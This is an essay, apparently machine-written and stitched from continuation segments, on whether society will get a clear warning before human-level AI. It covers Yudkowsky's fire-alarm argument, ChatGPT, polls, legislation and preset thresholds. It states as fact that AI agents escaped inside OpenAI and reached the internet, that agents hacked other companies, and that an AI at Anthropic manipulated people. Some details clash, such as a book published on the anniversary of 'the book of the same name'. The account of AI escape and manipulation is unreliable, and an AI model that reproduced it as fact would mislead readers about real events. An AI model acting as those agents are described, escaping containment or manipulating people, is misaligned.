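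These findings support a narrower version of Yudkowsky's claim. Other people's calm has the most influence when a sign is ambiguous, as he predicted the signs of AGI would be. It should have less influence on anyone who already thinks the danger is obvious.

The result is harder to apply to experts and governments. The students had a few minutes and didn't know each other, while governments have years, can employ people to investigate, and can run a survey to find out what everyone privately thinks. But governments also face obstacles that the students didn't, because people can make money from AI and acting on a warning can mean losing ground to a rival.

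People may also lack the power to act. Levine and colleagues counted 205 times that bystanders tried to intervene verbally while police officers killed George Floyd in 2020, and 177 of these attempts were addressed to the officers. The bystanders recognised the danger and said so, but couldn't make the officers stop.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts answered Yudkowsky in a 2021 essay, *Beyond fire alarms*. She doubted that real fire alarms work as he described, since people often ignore them or wait to see what others do. She also argued that groups can start to act without a single decisive signal. As evidence builds up, a few people act, which makes it easier for others to join them. On this view, whether people keep finding it easier to take AI seriously matters more than whether AI ever produces a fire alarm.

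Fire alarms also work partly because of fire drills. Children learn at school to leave the building when the bell rings, whether or not they can see a fire, so they already know what the bell means when they hear it. In 2017, nobody had settled in advance what would count as an alarm for AI. If a government had announced beforehand that a certain test result would trigger a certain response, an otherwise debatable result could have served as an alarm.

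### Chess, Go and ChatGPT

Some people once thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, most concluded that chess needed less intelligence than they had supposed. Yudkowsky defends this kind of reinterpretation, which AI enthusiasts often complain about, because the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

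Suppose a task is equally likely to need general intelligence or to have a shortcut. While AI is still far from general intelligence, it has a 20% chance of mastering the task this year if there is a shortcut and a 1% chance if there isn't. If it succeeds, the probability that there was a shortcut rises from 50% to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 95%.

But this explanation assumes that AI is far from general intelligence, so it can't also be evidence for that. Someone who explains away every success this way would never notice AI getting close. Yudkowsky suggested looking at the method behind each success. Deep Blue's techniques were hard to apply to anything else, while those behind AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player in 2016, seemed fairly general, so he learned more from AlphaGo.

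By that standard, the gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was a stronger sign than either, because it came from language models that could also write programs and answer questions about history. Sceptics could still object that Olympiad problems have known answers, until the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026. They could also object that a computer can check a proof but can't check whether a business plan is wise. This distinction is sensible, but it would be more useful as a forecast in which sceptics name a task requiring judgement that AI won't manage by 2028 and say what they would conclude if it did.

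ChatGPT, released in November 2022, came closest to a general alarm. Millions of people had impressive conversations with a machine, one of the signs that researchers had named. Within a year, researchers expected HLMI much sooner. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.

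Much of this fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's, because worrying about AI became respectable without general agreement that AGI was near. But no leading company announced the pause the letter had asked for, and companies responded to ChatGPT mainly by spending far more on building similar systems.

### Accidents as alarms

A visible accident might prompt people to act when an impressive ability can't, and 2026 had several. Yudkowsky, So8res (Nate Soares) and Sabien (2026) list them in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on the first anniversary of the book of the same name, which Soares co-wrote. AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. In July the agents hacked other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic an AI manipulated people. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that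 the events had been worse than its first announcements implied.

Yudkowsky and colleagues want the public to be alarmed, so they had a strong reason to stress such accidents. Even so, by their dates, about three months passed between the first escapes and the fuller account, which shows that an accident can be slow to alert people.

Accidents led OpenAI to change its practices. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. A longer list of changes followed a second pause. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds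 of an order to halt.

No forecast had led a company to do as much. But the company chose when to stop and restart, and the changes mostly dealt with containment. An 11-day pause delays human-level AI by about 11 days unless the company also works more slowly afterwards. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). It released the model's successor in November.

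Relying on accidents as warnings also requires some luck. The AI has to be capable enough to do something frightening but not capable enough to do something irreversible, and people have to find out about it. If progress is fast, there may not be much time between a frightening accident and an irreversible one.

### Waiting for better evidence

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepared for governments, described the problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the danger comes, especially if AI improves in sudden leaps.

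The dilemma is easier if evidence improves steadily, because a government can then choose a reasonable point between the two mistakes. Geoffrey Irving argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that evidence won't improve steadily. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and now works at Resolution, a non-profit research organisation. He thinks the most basic disagreements about AI safety will probably last until it's too late to change course, and that developers should pause now. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, but doesn't claim that the figure is precise.

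Irving gave more of his reasoning in June, when Tom Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. All the current evidence about whether AI will behave well comes from systems that are below human level in important ways. Irving expects a "phase shift" when AI becomes better than the people supervising it, and nobody has data from beyond that point. He recalled an earlier DeepMind model, Sparrow, that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems.

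This problem differs from the one Yudkowsky describes. People in a smoke-filled room can investigate if they stop worrying about how they look, but a government can't get test results from an AI that doesn't exist yet, however courageous its officials are.

The researchers found Sparrow's problem once they tested poems, so the story doesn't show that such failures are impossible to foresee. Irving worries that a serious failure in a superhuman system might not leave anyone a second attempt. He doesn't think research is hopeless, since Resolution is using mathematics and small experiments to imitate the problems expected above human level. If that works, it could provide some of the answers in time. His argument is strongest against waiting for ordinary tests of the latest model to settle the matter.

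### What people said in autumn 2026, and what they did

By autumn 2026 most Americans were worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports polling in which most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

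We can't infer much from these answers about when people expect human-level AI. A 58-year-old truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which could happen decades before machines can do every job. Most US adults in Anthropic's August survey also didn't share the high expectations that Anthropic's staff had for 2030. Many people therefore think AI is moving too fast but don't expect it to overtake them soon.

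AI researchers were worried too. More than half of those in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). That figure combines support for two very different policies, and researchers could express support in the survey without having to do or give up anything.

President Trump's position moved back and forth. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). Three weeks later he set up a task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI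 risks can be managed...*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

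A law can also depend on warning signs. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that Anthropic had circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If Yudkowsky and Irving are right, the government could rarely prove this in time.

Fear of looking foolish is a poor explanation for the lack of federal action by then. The polls had told everyone that everyone else was worried, and company leaders were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Competition explains more. Suppose the leaders of two AI companies each choose whether to slow down, and score the possible outcomes like this:

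| Choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, for a leader who thinks the danger is small | 4 | 1 |
| Race, for a leader who thinks the danger is large | 2 | 1 |

A leader who thinks the danger is small does better by racing whatever the rival does, so only an enforceable rule would help. If both leaders think the danger is large, each would rather slow down as long as the other does too, and credible promises could be enough to stop them from racing. Irving told Reed that fewer than ten people, mostly heads of companies and governments, could probably slow AI down if they agreed to, but that none of the company heads wanted to do so alone.

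### The case for restraint

People can notice a warning sign and still not act on it. A senator in November could read METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, Tadepalli's reasons for thinking the increase was smaller, and the expert panel's median date of 2050. The senator would be reasonable to want to know more before stopping a large industry. METR had also published its study only a month before, and Congress seldom passes a major law that quickly.

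A pause could also be hard to undo. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on massive investment, and that investors who were scared off might not return for a long time. The writer thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Few legislators would accept that comparison, but someone can reject it and still think a long halt would lead to deaths, for example by delaying medical research.

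KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that people would hardly forget to restart AI development when it is so useful. Irving accepts that stronger models would bring benefits sooner, but he expects existing ones to keep the economy growing for years as people learn to use them. If he is right, a pause of a year or two would do fairly little economic harm. Nobody has tried a pause on that scale, so predictions about how investors would react are guesses.

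The case for restraint is much stronger for some measures than for others. Irving distinguishes three kinds of measure: defences that any country can build alone, such as protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases; a last-minute pause of a few months; and an international treaty. A government can start building the defences without knowing when AGI will arrive. It can also require companies to report what they know, and give a regulator emergency powers, long before it decides whether to use those powers.

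### Thresholds fixed in advance

One way out of the evidence dilemma is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. A company or government commits to a particular action if it observes a specified sign, such as a certain score on a test. People who disagree about the date of human-level AI can still support such a commitment, since those who expect the threshold to be decades away expect that they won't have to act until then. Agreeing in advance also removes the need to argue about what the sign means once it appears.

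OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2023 was an early example. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards were added, and could continue developing it only if it rated high or lower. During 2025 the ratings rose in three of the areas, according to Epoch AI. Forecasters had given a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would also rise, from medium to high, but their forecast can't be checked because OpenAI removed that category in April.

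OpenAI may have had good reasons to remove the rule, since persuasion is hard to measure and a rule written in 2023 could easily have targeted the wrong danger. But OpenAI had made the promise, did the measuring itself, and could change the promise. The revised framework also allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is when a commitment to restraint would be hardest to keep. A law with an independent evaluator would be harder to rewrite under pressure, though also harder to correct.

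A threshold also has to come early enough to leave time for the response. If an ability doubles every *d* months, the response takes *a* months, and the danger begins at level *H*, the threshold should be no higher than

H / 2^(a/d).

Suppose the danger begins when AI has a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed. Horizons would double five times in that period, so Congress would have to pass the act when the horizon was about five hours. The best models had already passed that point by 2026. If the law were already in force and a regulator needed only 3.6 months to act, it could wait until the horizon reached about 84 hours, or two working weeks.
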